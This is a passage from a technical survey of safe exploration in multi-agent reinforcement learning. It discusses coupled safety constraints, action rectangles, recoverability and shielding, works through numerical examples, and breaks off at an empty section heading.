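The GoOSE experiments also left L out of the safety test, because L is hard to estimate for an unknown function, and certified each point from its own confidence interval. In the corridor, with a common smooth kernel that has a length scale of 2 and a prior standard deviation of 1, the measurement at position 0 gives a lower bound of about 0.16 at position 1 and −1.3 at position 2. These bounds happen to certify the same positions as the Lipschitz rule, but the result now depends on whether the designer chose a suitable kernel.

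### SafeMAC: several agents and one map

*Near-Optimal Multi-Agent Learning for Safe Coverage Control* (Prajapat, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) extends GoOSE to a team of agents. In coverage control, several agents spread out to observe together as much as possible of some quantity, such as the density of gorilla nests in a reserve. Each agent observes a limited area around itself, here called its disc. At first the agents know neither the density nor which locations are safe, so the paper's algorithm, SafeMAC, has to learn both.

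Each agent has its own pessimistic and optimistic safe sets, because an agent that starts on one side of a storm may be unable to cross to the other. SafeMAC groups agents into a batch when the regions they might safely reach overlap, then plans coverage separately for each batch.

Within a batch, SafeMAC places the discs one agent at a time. Each disc goes where it would add the most uncovered density, according to the upper bound on density. The algorithm then alternates between a coverage phase and an exploration phase. In the coverage phase, each agent aims to measure density at the point in its disc where density is most uncertain. Once the density in the discs is known well enough, the agents use the exploration phase to determine whether any locations in the discs whose safety is still uncertain are safe.

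If an agent has not certified its target, it expands its safe set towards the target as in GoOSE. The agents take measurements in synchronised rounds and use all the results to update shared models of density and safety. When new results change the region available to a batch, SafeMAC places the discs again. SafeMAC stops when the remaining uncertainty about density is small and every location in every disc is resolved.

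SafeMAC's guarantee has two parts. With probability at least 1 − δ, every location that any agent visits satisfies the safety constraint. The final coverage is also at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best safely reachable coverage, minus a small error. If that best coverage were 0.80, SafeMAC would guarantee about 0.51 minus the error. SafeMAC places the discs one at a time because finding the best joint placement is computationally hard, and this leads to the factor of 63%.

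Prajapat and colleagues ran three agents on a 30 × 30 grid in three simulated settings: random maps, maps with obstacles, and a gorilla reserve with dangerous weather, averaging results over 50 instances of each. SafeMAC achieved coverage comparable to a two-stage method that explores the whole safe region before optimising, and needed up to 50% fewer samples. Another baseline, which learned about safety only from incidental measurements, got stuck with poor coverage. Further tests used up to 15 agents and grids up to 60 cells wide. As in the GoOSE experiments, the agents used β = 3 rather than the larger value in the theorem.

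SafeMAC's constraint, however, depends only on location. If q(v) = 0.8 at some location, two drones may go there at the same moment, because q does not depend on where the other drone is. The obstacle maps test whether drones hit walls, but not whether they hit each other. Placing the discs to avoid double counting tends to spread the targets out, but that is part of the objective and does not keep two drones apart on the way there.

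The agents therefore share an objective and data, but their safety constraints are not coupled. The team is safe whenever each agent's location is safe, so the agents can occupy any combination of certified locations. This also explains why the single-agent proof carries over so well. A storm is equally dangerous to every drone, so one drone's measurement helps all of them and remains valid when the others change their plans.

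### When safety depends on everyone's position

The pessimistic rule can in principle handle a coupled constraint if q takes the positions of all agents as its input. With 20 locations and four agents, q then has 20⁴ = 160,000 possible inputs instead of 20. If each agent can stay put or move in one of four directions, each joint position has 5⁴ = 625 joint actions, so a safety function that depends on both positions and actions has 100 million possible inputs.

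Because of smoothness, the team does not need to visit every combination of positions, but the guarantees still weaken. SafeMDP's bound on the number of measurements grows with the number of states in the safely reachable region. If nearly all positions are safe, that region has about 8,000 times as many states for the four agents together as for one. The computation needed to fit a standard Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as many measurements take about a thousand times as much computation.

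Sometimes the constraint's structure makes the problem smaller. If the only joint requirement is that no two robots come too close, the team is safe exactly when each of its six pairs is safe. If the robots are also interchangeable, the agents can learn one function of two positions, with 400 possible inputs, and use it for every pair. A weight limit on a bridge is harder to split into pairs, because three robots may exceed it even when any two of them would not.

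Working with joint positions also changes the Lipschitz constant. Let q be the gap between two robots on a line minus the smallest safe gap. If only one robot moves at a time, q changes by at most 1 per unit of travel, so an engineer who tests the robots separately, or under a rule that makes them take turns, will conclude that L = 1. Now suppose the lower bound on q is 1.5 and both robots move one unit. The straight-line distance between the old and new joint positions is √2 ≈ 1.41, so with L = 1 the rule computes 1.5 − 1.41 = 0.09 and certifies the move. But if the robots drive towards each other, the gap shrinks by 2 and q can fall to −0.5. With the correct constant for the joint function, √2, the rule computes 1.5 − √2 × √2 = −0.5 and rejects the move.

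### What goes wrong when the others learn

The joint function q has an advantage over separate ones because it stays fixed while the agents learn, provided that it includes everything they do that affects safety and the physics doesn't change. As their policies change, the agents may try different inputs, but their earlier measurements remain valid.

An agent that models safety as a function of only its own position or action has a much smaller problem to solve. But that problem is non-stationary, as described earlier, so several of the assumptions behind safe-set expansion fail.

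The single-agent theorems assume that the safety function is fixed, but a partner's behavior can change it. At a junction, for example, the average safety value of entering might fall from 1.8 to −0.7 once the partner stops waiting. Even the starting set may become unsafe if its choices were safe only because of how the partners first behaved.

The method assumes that old measurements remain valid. Suppose the agent has ten measurements from the early period that average 1.8, each with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and then collects ten more that average −0.7. The model's estimate is now about 0.55, with a lower bound of about 0.48 at β = 3, so the junction stays certified. The lower bound falls below zero only after 24 new measurements in total, all taken in an unsafe situation.

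SafeMDP and GoOSE would react even more slowly. Both keep the highest lower bound found so far, so that a certified point stays certified. This is a harmless way to use all the evidence when q is fixed, but if q has changed, the lower bound stays near its old value permanently. Both also keep the lowest upper bound, which may eventually fall below the lower bound. A designer could use that contradiction as an alarm, but it would appear only after the agent had measured the unsafe situation many times.

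SafeMDP's check that a robot can return safely assumes that an action always leads to the same next state, which is no longer true when another robot may be in the way. In a corridor one robot wide, for example, the first robot can enter a dead end after checking that every cell on the return path is safe. If a second robot follows it in, the first is trapped even though the cells are still safe. Checking both robots' positions together solves the problem only if the second robot will back out when necessary. If the second robot follows its own policy, the first needs a route that stays open whatever the second does.

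### Methods that include the other agents

A few Gaussian process methods do deal with joint safety. *Multi-Agent Safe Planning with Gaussian Processes* (Zhu, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2020) treats individual and joint safety separately. For individual safety, such as avoiding steep ground, each robot learns an unknown function much as in SafeMDP. For joint safety, such as avoiding collisions, each robot receives a complete list of the forbidden joint states in advance, so it only has to predict what the other robots will do, not learn by trial and error which joint states are dangerous.

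To make that prediction, a robot assumes that the others mix two common exploration strategies, and it estimates the settings of each strategy from the moves it observes. It then computes a lower bound on the probability of avoiding the forbidden states and permits an action only if the bound exceeds a threshold c. For example, if c = 0.9 and a partner may enter the same cell with probability up to 0.2, the bound is 0.8 and the robot must choose another action. When no action passes both safety tests, the robot takes the one with the least joint risk, even if it leads onto ground that is too steep. The method can adapt to changes in the partners' behaviour, but it doesn't guarantee that a safe action will always be available. The prediction may also fail if a partner learns in a way that the two strategies don't describe.

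Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems*, address an unknown, coupled constraint. Each of N agents tunes the parameters of its own controller, such as how strongly a vehicle in a convoy reacts to the one ahead. The agents then run an experiment together and all receive the same noisy measurement of their score, f(a₁, …, a_N). The true score must be at least h in every experiment. Tokmak and colleagues call safe optimisation in this distributed setting an open challenge.

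Each agent knows only its own parameters and those of its immediate neighbours. The same known parameters can produce different scores because agents further away have changed theirs. Tokmak and colleagues account for this by adding time as an input to the Gaussian process. The agent uses its neighbours' parameters directly and treats the effect of more distant agents as a trend, which it extrapolates one step ahead. It then certifies parameters as safe if the predicted lower bound on their score is above h.

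The kernel models that trend on the assumption that agents exploring safely tend to make small changes at first, larger ones as their safe sets grow, and small ones again as they settle. It therefore allows more abrupt changes in the middle of training. Over 50 rounds, the weight on abrupt change is 0.25 at round 25 and 0.09 at rounds 5 and 45.

This avoids modelling every agent's parameters, but it makes safety depend on a forecast of how distant agents will learn. The confidence bounds assume that each agent's changing score function fits the kernel and has a known limit on its roughness. That assumption may fail if a distant agent makes an unusually large change near the end, when the kernel models only small changes. A certificate for a combination of neighbours' parameters is useful only if the neighbours apply that combination. Tokmak and colleagues demonstrated the method on numerical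 examples and a simulated vehicle convoy, so there is not yet evidence from physical systems.

### Making every agent play the same action

Another way to avoid dangerous combinations is to allow no combinations. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall, 2025) studies a network whose members repeatedly choose an action with an unknown average reward. In a bandit problem like this one, actions earn rewards but do not change a state. In each round, the expected reward averaged across the network must be at least 1 − α times that of a known baseline action. A recommendation service might use such a rule to ensure that no experiment is much worse than its existing recommendations.

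A coordinator picks one agent at random, that agent chooses an action, and all agents play it. The chosen agent permits only actions that meet the requirement for every reward model consistent with its data. If it has too little data, it plays the baseline action plus a small random component:

x = (1 − ρ)x_b + ρζ, with ρ = αr_l/(S + r_h).

Here ζ is a random direction, S limits how much reward that direction can lose, and r_l and r_h are the lowest and highest possible baseline rewards. The reward falls by at most ρ(r_b + S), where r_b is the current baseline reward, and this never exceeds αr_b. With α = 0.1, S = 1, r_l = 0.5 and r_h = 0.7, ρ is about 0.03. So the agents can explore safely from the first round, but only about 3% of each exploratory action comes from the random direction.

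After each new action, the agents exchange results with their neighbours over several rounds while repeating that action. Pooling the results of N agents reduces the effect of noise by a factor of √N. The proof assumes that the reward parameters stay fixed and that the baseline's expected rewards are known. Because all agents play the same action, none has to work out which actions are safe given another agent's choice. The safety requirement applies only to the network's average reward. If two agents expect rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 from an action, their average of 0.5 meets a minimum of 0.45, even though the second agent expects only 0.1.

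### Recent single-agent methods

Gaussian processes over explicit lists of states become impractical for complex robots. Recent single-agent methods are more scalable, although they limit accumulated cost and do not certify each point separately. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a cautious policy that is already safe, perhaps because engineers trained it on recorded data or in a simulator. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets a new policy act only while

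cost so far + pessimistic estimate of future cost < d,

with later costs discounted. The future estimate assumes that the cautious policy takes over after the next action. With a budget of d = 10 and a cost so far of 6, the new policy may take an action with an estimated future cost of 3. If the estimate is 5, the cautious policy takes over at once.

Under the paper's assumptions, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode with high probability. The proof requires fixed dynamics with known limits on how quickly they vary, and the safe policy to fall back on. The safe set is now implicit and consists of whatever the new policy can do while leaving the cautious policy enough of the budget to finish the episode. Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on simulated benchmarks and real hardware.

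*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) describes COX-Q, an algorithm that uses a lighter check. It moves each exploratory action towards higher estimated reward, but shortens the step if the estimated cost would pass the limit. If the limit is 10, the current estimate is 8 and cost rises by 4 per unit of step, the agent may move at most half a unit. In tests on robot movement, navigation and simulated driving, Li and colleagues report that the method kept cost under control during data collection. They warn that it does not control cost effectively when the cost estimates are poor, as they may be early in training.

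Both methods could treat the team as one agent with a central controller, which would then face the joint states and actions described above. SOOPER requires fixed dynamics. If the agents learn separately, this requirement fails and the fallback may become unsafe. For example, a car that stops whenever it is unsure may be safe while other cars keep their distance, but stopping can cause a collision once the car behind has learned to follow more closely.

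## What must a safe set contain when agents affect one another?

The safe set has to describe combinations of actions, because a list of safe actions for one car cannot include a condition on what the car behind it does. Each agent must also be able to use the set while choosing only its own action.

### From joint actions to conditional safe sets

Let S(x) be the set of all joint actions that do no harm at state x. In the 0/1 example, S(x) = {(0,0), (1,0), (0,1)}. A central controller could permit these three and block (1,1).

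An agent that chooses for itself needs to know which of its own actions are safe given what the others do. These actions form its conditional safe set,

Sᵢ(x, a₋ᵢ) = {aᵢ : (aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ∈ S(x)}.

Agent 1's safe set is {0,1} if agent 2 plays 0 and {0} if agent 2 plays 1. Li and Azizan (2024) define a set of the same form in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, but add a condition on what can happen afterwards.

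The agents move at the same time, so agent 1 does not know which of its two conditional sets applies. The most cautious solution keeps only the actions that appear in both. That leaves {0} for agent 1 and, by symmetry, {0} for agent 2. The team is then safe whatever either agent learns, but it can never play (1,0), which has the highest reward.

Sometimes an agent has no action that is safe for every action its partner might take. Suppose two robots hold opposite ends of a tray, and each can keep still (0) or lift (1). The tray stays level if both do the same thing and tips if only one lifts, so the safe joint actions are (0,0) and (1,1). Each robot's conditional safe set is {0} if its partner keeps still and {1} if its partner lifts. These sets share no action, so the cautious rule leaves both robots without a permitted action.

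### Action rectangles

An action rectangle gives each agent its own list of permitted actions, Rᵢ, and allows every combination:

R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ.

Melcer (2024) states the safety condition in a research poster: every joint action that the separate lists can produce must be safe. In the 0/1 example, the cautious rectangle {0} × {0} lies inside two larger safe ones:

- {0,1} × {0}, which contains (0,0) and (1,0)
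- {0} × {0,1}, which contains (0,0) and (0,1)

Neither rectangle can grow without admitting (1,1), and each gives one agent a choice of actions and the other none. Suppose each agent works out both rectangles for itself and adopts the one that gives it the choice. Agent 1 takes its list from {0,1} × {0} and agent 2 takes its list from {0} × {0,1}. Both rectangles are safe, but because the agents have adopted different ones, each has the list {0,1} and their combined lists allow (1,1). If each picks at random from its list, they have an accident on a quarter of steps.

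Rectangles matter even if nobody lists the permitted actions. When agents randomise independently, the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities, so any combination of actions that the agents sometimes use can occur. The possible joint actions therefore form a rectangle, and a ban on violations requires that whole rectangle to lie inside S(x). For example, two agents that independently try to randomise between (1,0) and (0,1) will sometimes play (1,1), but agents that follow a shared random signal can avoid it.

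### The price of separate permissions

The loss grows with the size of the team. Suppose ten agents each choose whether to use a resource, and at most three may use it at once. The number of safe joint actions is

1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176,

counting the ways in which zero, one, two or three agents can use it. In a safe rectangle, at most three agents can have permission to use the resource, since otherwise four of them might do so together. The largest rectangle therefore gives three agents a free choice and requires the other seven to abstain. It holds 2³ = 8 joint actions, less than 5% of the safe ones. The cautious rule does even worse. Any agent that uses the resource might be the fourth, so it permits only the joint action in which nobody does.

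Whether this matters depends on who needs the resource. If the agents are interchangeable and always have work for it, the rectangle wastes no capacity, because three agents can use the resource on every step. If each agent instead needs it on a random 10% of steps, average demand is 1 agent per step. A central controller that sees which agents need the resource can serve an average of about 0.99 agents per step, while the fixed rectangle serves 0.3.

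The number of permitted actions is a poor measure of how good a rectangle is. A long list can keep many low-value actions and still exclude the combination that gives the highest reward, and a shorter list can make coordination easier to learn. Adalat and colleagues define a measure of the share of available actions that an agent's list keeps, but they do not use it as their objective.

Counting joint actions at one state also leaves out what happens next, what the agents know and how they learn. A safe set for agents that learn together must reflect how the safety of each agent's action depends on what the others do, keep recovery possible, remain valid as policies change, rely only on information the agents have, and specify which agents may use the remaining safety margin. Different papers mostly treat these five requirements separately.

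### Joint dependence

A designer can test for joint dependence by comparing the effect of a joint change with the effects of the same changes made separately. Define the interaction as

I = [c(1,1) − c(0,0)] − [c(1,0) − c(0,0)] − [c(0,1) − c(0,0)].

In the 0/1 example, with a cost of 1 for (1,1), the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, because the two changes are harmful only when made together. For the tray, with a cost of 1 whenever it tips, the interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 = −2, because the tray tips when one agent lifts alone but stays level when both lift. An interaction of zero means that the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects.

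The safe set may not be a rectangle even when interaction is zero. For example, two machines might each draw one kilowatt when running, on a circuit that can supply only one kilowatt. Their total load is the sum of their individual loads, so its interaction is zero, but the safe joint actions are the same three as in the 0/1 example. The agents depend on each other because they share a limit. Testing the load for interaction would not detect this dependence, but testing a penalty of 1 for each overload would. A more direct test is whether one agent's conditional safe set changes from one non-empty set to another when a partner changes its action.

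Some formulations can represent this dependence only indirectly. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021) introduced the MACPO algorithm and defined each agent's costs as functions of the state and that agent's own action. Such a cost must be the same for agent 1 at (1,0) and (1,1), because agent 1 takes the same action in both. The algorithm can still assign a cost to a collision if the next state records it. Kushwaha and colleagues use a definition of a constrained Markov game that avoids the problem by letting each cost depend on the full joint action.

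### Recoverability

The safe set must also leave out joint actions that make later harm unavoidable, as with the two cars too close to the junction to stop. For a single agent, *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) requires that from every safe state, some sequence of actions keeps all later states safe. An action is then safe if every state it could lead to next is safe.

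Recovery may require all the agents to act. Suppose two robots drive towards each other along a line at two cells per step. At the start of each step, each can reduce its speed by one, and neither can reverse. Let h be the gap between them minus the smallest safe gap. If both brake, each moves one more cell and then stops, so h falls by two. From h = 2, they stop exactly at the smallest safe gap. At h = 1, they are still far enough apart, but h falls to −1 even if both brake as hard as they can.

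If only one robot brakes, the gap closes by three cells in the first step and by two in every step after that. So one robot cannot keep the pair safe if the other never brakes, however large the gap is. From h = 2, the two robots can recover together, but neither can guarantee recovery alone.

Li and Azizan measure recoverability with a safety value. They give the team a joint safety policy that ignores reward and tries only to keep h from falling below zero. The value of a state is the smallest discounted h that the team would encounter if it followed this policy from then on:

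V(x) = inf γₕᵗ⁺¹ h(xₜ), over t = 0, 1, 2, …

With γₕ = 0.9 and both robots braking, V is 0 starting from h = 2 and −0.81 starting from h = 1. A non-negative value means the policy keeps the team safe indefinitely. Li and Azizan count a joint action as safe if it leads to a state with a non-negative value, from which the team could still recover by switching to the safety policy.

This gives a formal definition. A **coupled safe set** consists of a set K of joint states and, for each state x in K, a non-empty set A(x) of joint actions, such that

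1. every state in K satisfies the safety requirement, and
2. every joint action in A(x) leads only to states in K.

A team that starts in K and always chooses from A(x) never leaves K. This follows by induction because each step ends in another state with the same two properties. If the agents choose separately, each A(x) must also contain a rectangle (a product of one action set per agent) from which they choose.

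Adalat and colleagues compute such a set by elimination, for a model with finitely many states. They begin with all states and delete any that break the safety rule or have no rectangle that keeps the team within the remaining states. Each deletion may leave other states without a suitable rectangle, so they repeat the process until nothing changes. Requiring a rectangle reduces the agents' choice of actions. It does not shrink the region in which they can stay safe, as long as every agent knows which rectangle applies, because a single joint action is already a rectangle with one action per agent.

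Li and Azizan's method finds a larger safe set when the safety policy is better. It improves one agent's safety policy at a time, so for ten agents with five actions each, it compares 50 individual actions at each state instead of about 9.8 million joint ones. However, the team can get stuck when improvement requires several agents to change their policies together. For example, if the two robots with the tray stand in the path of a closing door, neither can help by stepping away alone, although both could step away together. The method may therefore classify a recoverable state as unsafe, but the exact version does not classify an unrecoverable state as safe.

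### Validity while policies change

An agent's conditional safe set changes when its partner's policy changes. Agents that update at the same time can therefore collide, as the two drivers did when each had just seen the other wait.

Li and Azizan avoid this by updating the agents in sequence, with each recomputing its safe actions after the previous agent's change. They prove that no agent runs out of safe actions, because its previous action is still safe given the changes so far. However, the order of updates can determine the outcome. If both agents in the 0/1 example start at 0, and agent 2 goes first and gains from playing 1, the team may settle at (0,1). Agent 1 then cannot safely switch to 1, even though the team would earn more at (1,0).

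The proof applies to an exact method with finitely many states and actions. For larger problems, Li and Azizan developed MADAC, which estimates the safety values with neural networks and discourages unsafe actions with a penalty. In tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, MADAC earned much more reward than MACPO and another constrained method, with equal or fewer violations. However, the exact method's guarantee does not carry over to MADAC. While collecting data, MADAC samples each agent's action independently, so two agents can still try an unsafe combination of actions.

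With a fixed rectangle, agents don't need to update their policies in sequence. Every combination of actions from their lists is safe, so they can change their policies as much and as often as they like. Giving up some choices protects the agents against non-stationarity, but the protection ends as soon as one agent gives any probability to an action outside its list.

A limit on expected cost can tolerate some change in teammates' policies. Suppose an agent has certified its policy against its teammates' current policies, with an expected cost per step of C₀ and a limit of d, which leaves a slack of m = d − C₀. Let Dⱼ be the later change in teammate j's policy, measured by total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of actions. For example, if a teammate with two actions raises the probability of one from 5% to 12.5%, Dⱼ = 0.075.

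If the cost always lies between 0 and L, a change of Dⱼ in one teammate's policy can raise the expected cost by at most L·Dⱼ. In the worst case, that much probability moves from a joint action that costs 0 to one that costs L. Changing the teammates' policies one after another and adding the effects gives

C ≤ C₀ + L(D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₖ).

The certificate therefore remains valid as long as L times the total change is at most m. With a slack of m = 0.3 and a sensitivity of L = 2, the teammates may change by at most 0.15 in total. If two teammates share this equally, each may change by at most 0.075.

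This certificate is an illustration, not a published method. It covers one step from a fixed state and assumes the agents randomise independently and the certified agent's own policy stays the same. It explains the earlier failure, in which both agents certified action 1 while their partner played 1 on only 5% of steps. With a limit of 0.1 and L = 1, the slack was 0.05, so the partner could safely have increased its use of action 1 from 5% to 10%. The partner instead increased it to 90%, which was 17 times the allowed change.

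A policy's change is its distance from the certified policy, not from the latest update. A teammate that moves by 0.01 per update in the same direction can therefore make seven updates before the agents have to measure the cost again. The new certificate may well have less slack than the old one.

The nearest published result is the bound behind MACPO, as Kushwaha and colleagues present it. It limits the rise in an agent's long-run cost by a term for the agent's own change plus a coefficient times the sum of all agents' policy changes. The bound measures these changes by KL divergence, another measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The coefficient is

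ν = 4γ/(1 − γ)² × the largest cost advantage,

where γ discounts later costs and the cost advantage is how much an action raises or lowers expected future cost compared with the policy's average. With γ = 0.99 and a largest advantage of 1, ν is about 39,600. If the agent's own policy stays fixed, a slack of 0.3 lets each of two teammates change by a KL divergence of about 0.0000038, which corresponds to a total variation distance of at most 0.0014. That is about 50 times less than in the one-step illustration, because a small change in behaviour can lead the team into different states for many steps. The bound assumes the worst, so actual costs may rise far less, but agents that obeyed it strictly would learn very slowly.

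### Enough local information

An agent can use a safe rectangle only if it can work out which list applies to it. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that no single agent can evaluate a constraint such as the distance between any two drones, and that with limited communication it may not learn the others' positions in time. Adalat and colleagues require each agent to be able to compute its own list from its observation history and from knowing which agreement is in force. It doesn't need to know the other agents' lists.

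An agent that cannot distinguish two states can safely use only the actions on its list in both. Suppose the rectangle is {0,1} × {0} in state x and {0} × {0,1} in state y. If agent 1 cannot tell x from y, it has to play 0 in both, while an agent 2 that can tell them apart can still play 0 or 1 in y. The two lists may have no action in common. If the tray must stay still in x and rise in y, an agent that cannot tell the two states apart has no safe action.

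The ten agents could share their resource by a timetable, with agents 1 to 3 going first, then agents 4 to 6, and so on. Each agent needs only a clock to know when its turn is. But if agent 3's clock runs one step late, agent 3 may still be using the resource when agents 4 to 6 begin, making four users at once.

Shields are filters that block or replace unsafe actions. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) note in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* that earlier work on shields assumed all agents observe the same information, which is not true of most real tasks. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compiles a rule for the whole team into separate shields that each run on one agent's observations, with no communication. In its case study, the shields eliminated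 collisions while the agents still performed their task.

In some physical systems, an agent needs to know only about its neighbours. *Distributed Safe Learning using an Invariance-based Safety Framework* (2020) describes a simulation of 25 masses connected by springs and dampers. Neighbouring masses exert forces on each other, so the limits on each mass change with its neighbours' positions and speeds. The safety framework kept the whole system within its limits even when the exploration algorithm proposed inputs that would have driven some masses close to or beyond them.

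### Who may use the remaining margin?

Even when all the agents know the safe set, their combined actions can be unsafe if nobody has decided which agent may change its action. At (0,0) in the 0/1 example, one agent can safely switch to 1, but not both. The safe set is symmetric, so it doesn't determine which agent should switch.

Existing methods often use a technical convention to decide which agent gets more actions. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from one safe joint action and add actions to the agents' lists as long as every combination remains safe. Starting from (0,0), the agent the procedure tries first gets action 1 as well as 0, and the other gets only 0. Adalat and colleagues choose the rectangle with the longest lists in total and break ties by the number of joint actions. The two larger rectangles in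 the 0/1 example tie on both counts, so the method chooses between them using a fixed ordering of the actions.

A central filter must make the same choice when both agents propose action 1. The filter in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* changes as few agents' actions as possible. Replacing (1,1) with either (1,0) or (0,1) changes one action, so the rule permits both, even though only (1,0) gives the team its highest reward. If the filter always overrides the same agent, that agent also never learns what its action 1 would achieve.

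A designer could instead charge each agent for the risk it adds, which Kushwaha and colleagues discuss as a way to assign responsibility. At (1,1), the cost would fall by 1 if either agent returned to 0, so each agent is charged 1. The charges add up to 2 for an accident that costs 1, and the extra 1 comes from the interaction between the agents. These charges can still teach both agents to avoid the accident, but they add up to too much if the designer wants to divide a fixed budget. If the designer instead adds the agents one at a time, the first is charged 0 and the second is charged 1. Averaging over both orders gives each agent a charge of 0.5.

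If agents can divide a margin continuously, there are more ways to share it. In the policy-change illustration, a designer could split the total allowance of 0.15 by giving 0.10 to a teammate that still has much to learn and 0.05 to one that has nearly finished. Moving agents can likewise divide the distance between them. A split works only if all agents use the same one and their shares add up to no more than the total.

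### What may an agent assume about the others?

One agent's safe set always depends on an assumption about the other agents. In the 0/1 example, agent 1 could make any of the following assumptions.

| Assumption about agent 2 | Agent 1 may play | Circumstances in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| It may play anything | 0 | None, if the model of the environment is correct |
| It plays 1 with probability at most 2% | 0 or 1, if a 2% risk is acceptable | Agent 2 changes its policy |
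| It has committed to playing 0 | 0 or 1 | Agent 2 breaks the commitment |

Worst-case reasoning needs no information about the partners and remains valid however they learn. It suits encounters between unfamiliar agents, such as cars from different manufacturers, when it leaves them a useful action, but often it leaves none. Adalat and colleagues tested six simulated team tasks, and in three of them no set of separate filters could enforce the chosen safety rule regardless of what the other agents did.

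An agent that predicts its partners' behavior can recover some of the lost actions, but only if the predictions are good. Zhu and colleagues note that without assumptions about the reward the agents pursue, an agent would have to repeatedly observe every possible configuration of the team to learn the others' policies. Acting on a prediction can also make it wrong, as happened when each agent certified action 1 as safe because the other rarely played it.

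Commitments prevent this because they restrict what the partner may do rather than only predicting it. In Pressure Plate, a task that Adalat and colleagues tested, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through. The runner can safely enter a doorway only once the holders have committed to stay until it reaches the goal, because otherwise they may leave at any time. The commitment gives the runner more freedom by limiting the holders' freedom, and a filter on each holder's actions can enforce it.

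The agents also need a safe way to change their commitments. Suppose agents 1 and 2 in the 0/1 example agree to swap roles, so that agent 1 will keep to 0 and agent 2 may play 1. If agent 2 starts using its new permission one step before agent 1 gives up its old one, both can play 1. Adalat and colleagues avoid such overlaps by allowing changes only when an episode ends and the environment resets. Robots that operate continuously have no reset, so they would need an intermediate step in which both agents are restricted to 0.

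## Can filters on each agent's actions keep the team safe?

A holder's commitment to stay on its plate protects the runner only if something prevents the holder from leaving. A shield can do this by checking each action an agent proposes before it takes effect, during training and afterwards. For a single agent, a program can compute the shield from a safety rule and a model of the environment. Giving each agent in a team its own shield is harder, because the shields must not block safe combinations of actions that the task needs.

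### Building a shield for one agent

Engineers usually write the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" (G) and "next" (X) to ordinary logic. Suppose a pump must never run for three steps in a row. The rule is then

G(¬run ∨ X¬run ∨ XX¬run),

which means that at every step, the pump is off now, on the next step or on the step after that. A finite record is enough to prove that the pump broke this rule, which makes it a safety rule. A program can translate such a rule into an automaton, a simple machine with finitely many states that detects violations. Here the automaton counts how many steps in a row the pump has run (0, 1 or 2) and has one further state for a violation.

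The program then combines the automaton with a model of the pump. Suppose the pump may run for one more step after a stop order. The program treats this as a game in which the agent gives an order and the environment picks any outcome that the model allows. It removes the violation state, then repeatedly removes states where every available order could lead to a removed state, until no such states remain.

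If the count is 2 and the agent has not yet ordered a stop, either order could lead to a third running step, so the program removes this state. At a count of 1, the agent can no longer let the pump keep running, but it can still order a stop, so the state remains. The remaining states form the winning region, the largest region from which the agent can always avoid a violation. The shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the system in this region. A filter that checked only the next step would let the pump keep running at a count of 1, because a second running step breaks no rule.

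The game does not include probabilities, so a pump that responds late once in a million stops gets the same shield as one that responds late half the time. The guarantee therefore covers every run the model allows, but the shield may be stricter than the designer needs.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, 2024) describes two ways to apply a shield. In pre-shielding, the agent chooses from a list of safe actions. In post-shielding, the agent chooses freely and the shield replaces any unsafe choice.

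A single agent also has one best shield. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) explains that the union of all the shields for a rule is itself a shield, and that it permits the most actions. This doesn't hold for a team whose members choose separately, because combining two safe action rectangles can allow an unsafe joint action, as in the 0/1 example.

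### One shield for the whole team

The simplest way to shield a team is to treat all the agents as one player and filter their joint actions. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues illustrate this in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* with two agents in a row of six cells. Each can move left, move right or stay, but they may not share a cell or swap places. The shield tracks only the distance between them. If the agent in cell 4 tries to enter cell 3 while the other stays there, the shield makes both stay and gives the agent that tried to move a penalty of 1. If one empty cell separates them, the shield also stops them from entering it at the same time.

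The shield does not need a full model of the environment. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that for a rescue mission, low-resolution satellite images might be enough to build a shield, although the robots would still have to learn the details of the terrain. But the computation needed for a central shield grows exponentially with the number of agents. On their grid maps, where each agent had five actions, they could not compute one for more than two agents.

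They therefore also tested factored shields, each responsible for one part of the map, such as a block of 3 × 3 cells. An agent can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow it. Otherwise, it stays where it is. In two navigation tasks with four agents, factored shields prevented every collision over 20,000 training episodes. Without shields, the same learning algorithm caused about 207 collisions in one task and 14,419 in the other. However, the unshielded agents earned more reward in the second task.

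Penalties alone were a poor substitute for a shield. When ElSayed-Aly and colleagues raised the penalty for collisions, independent Q-learners still collided on some maps, and on two maps they learned to stop trying to reach their targets. At the standard penalty, though, independent learners had no collisions on one of those two maps when evaluated after training. Training without a shield can therefore produce a safe policy, but with no guarantee in advance.

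Factored shields still need fast communication between the agents and the shields responsible for them, and they help less when many agents crowd into one region. *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding* proposes shields that split and merge as agents move, and claims formal guarantees. Brorholt and colleagues dispute that dynamic shielding guarantees lasting safety, because its shields check only a fixed number of steps ahead. For example, if the shields check three steps ahead and two vehicles need five steps to stop, the shields may detect the danger too late.

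### Splitting a shield between the agents

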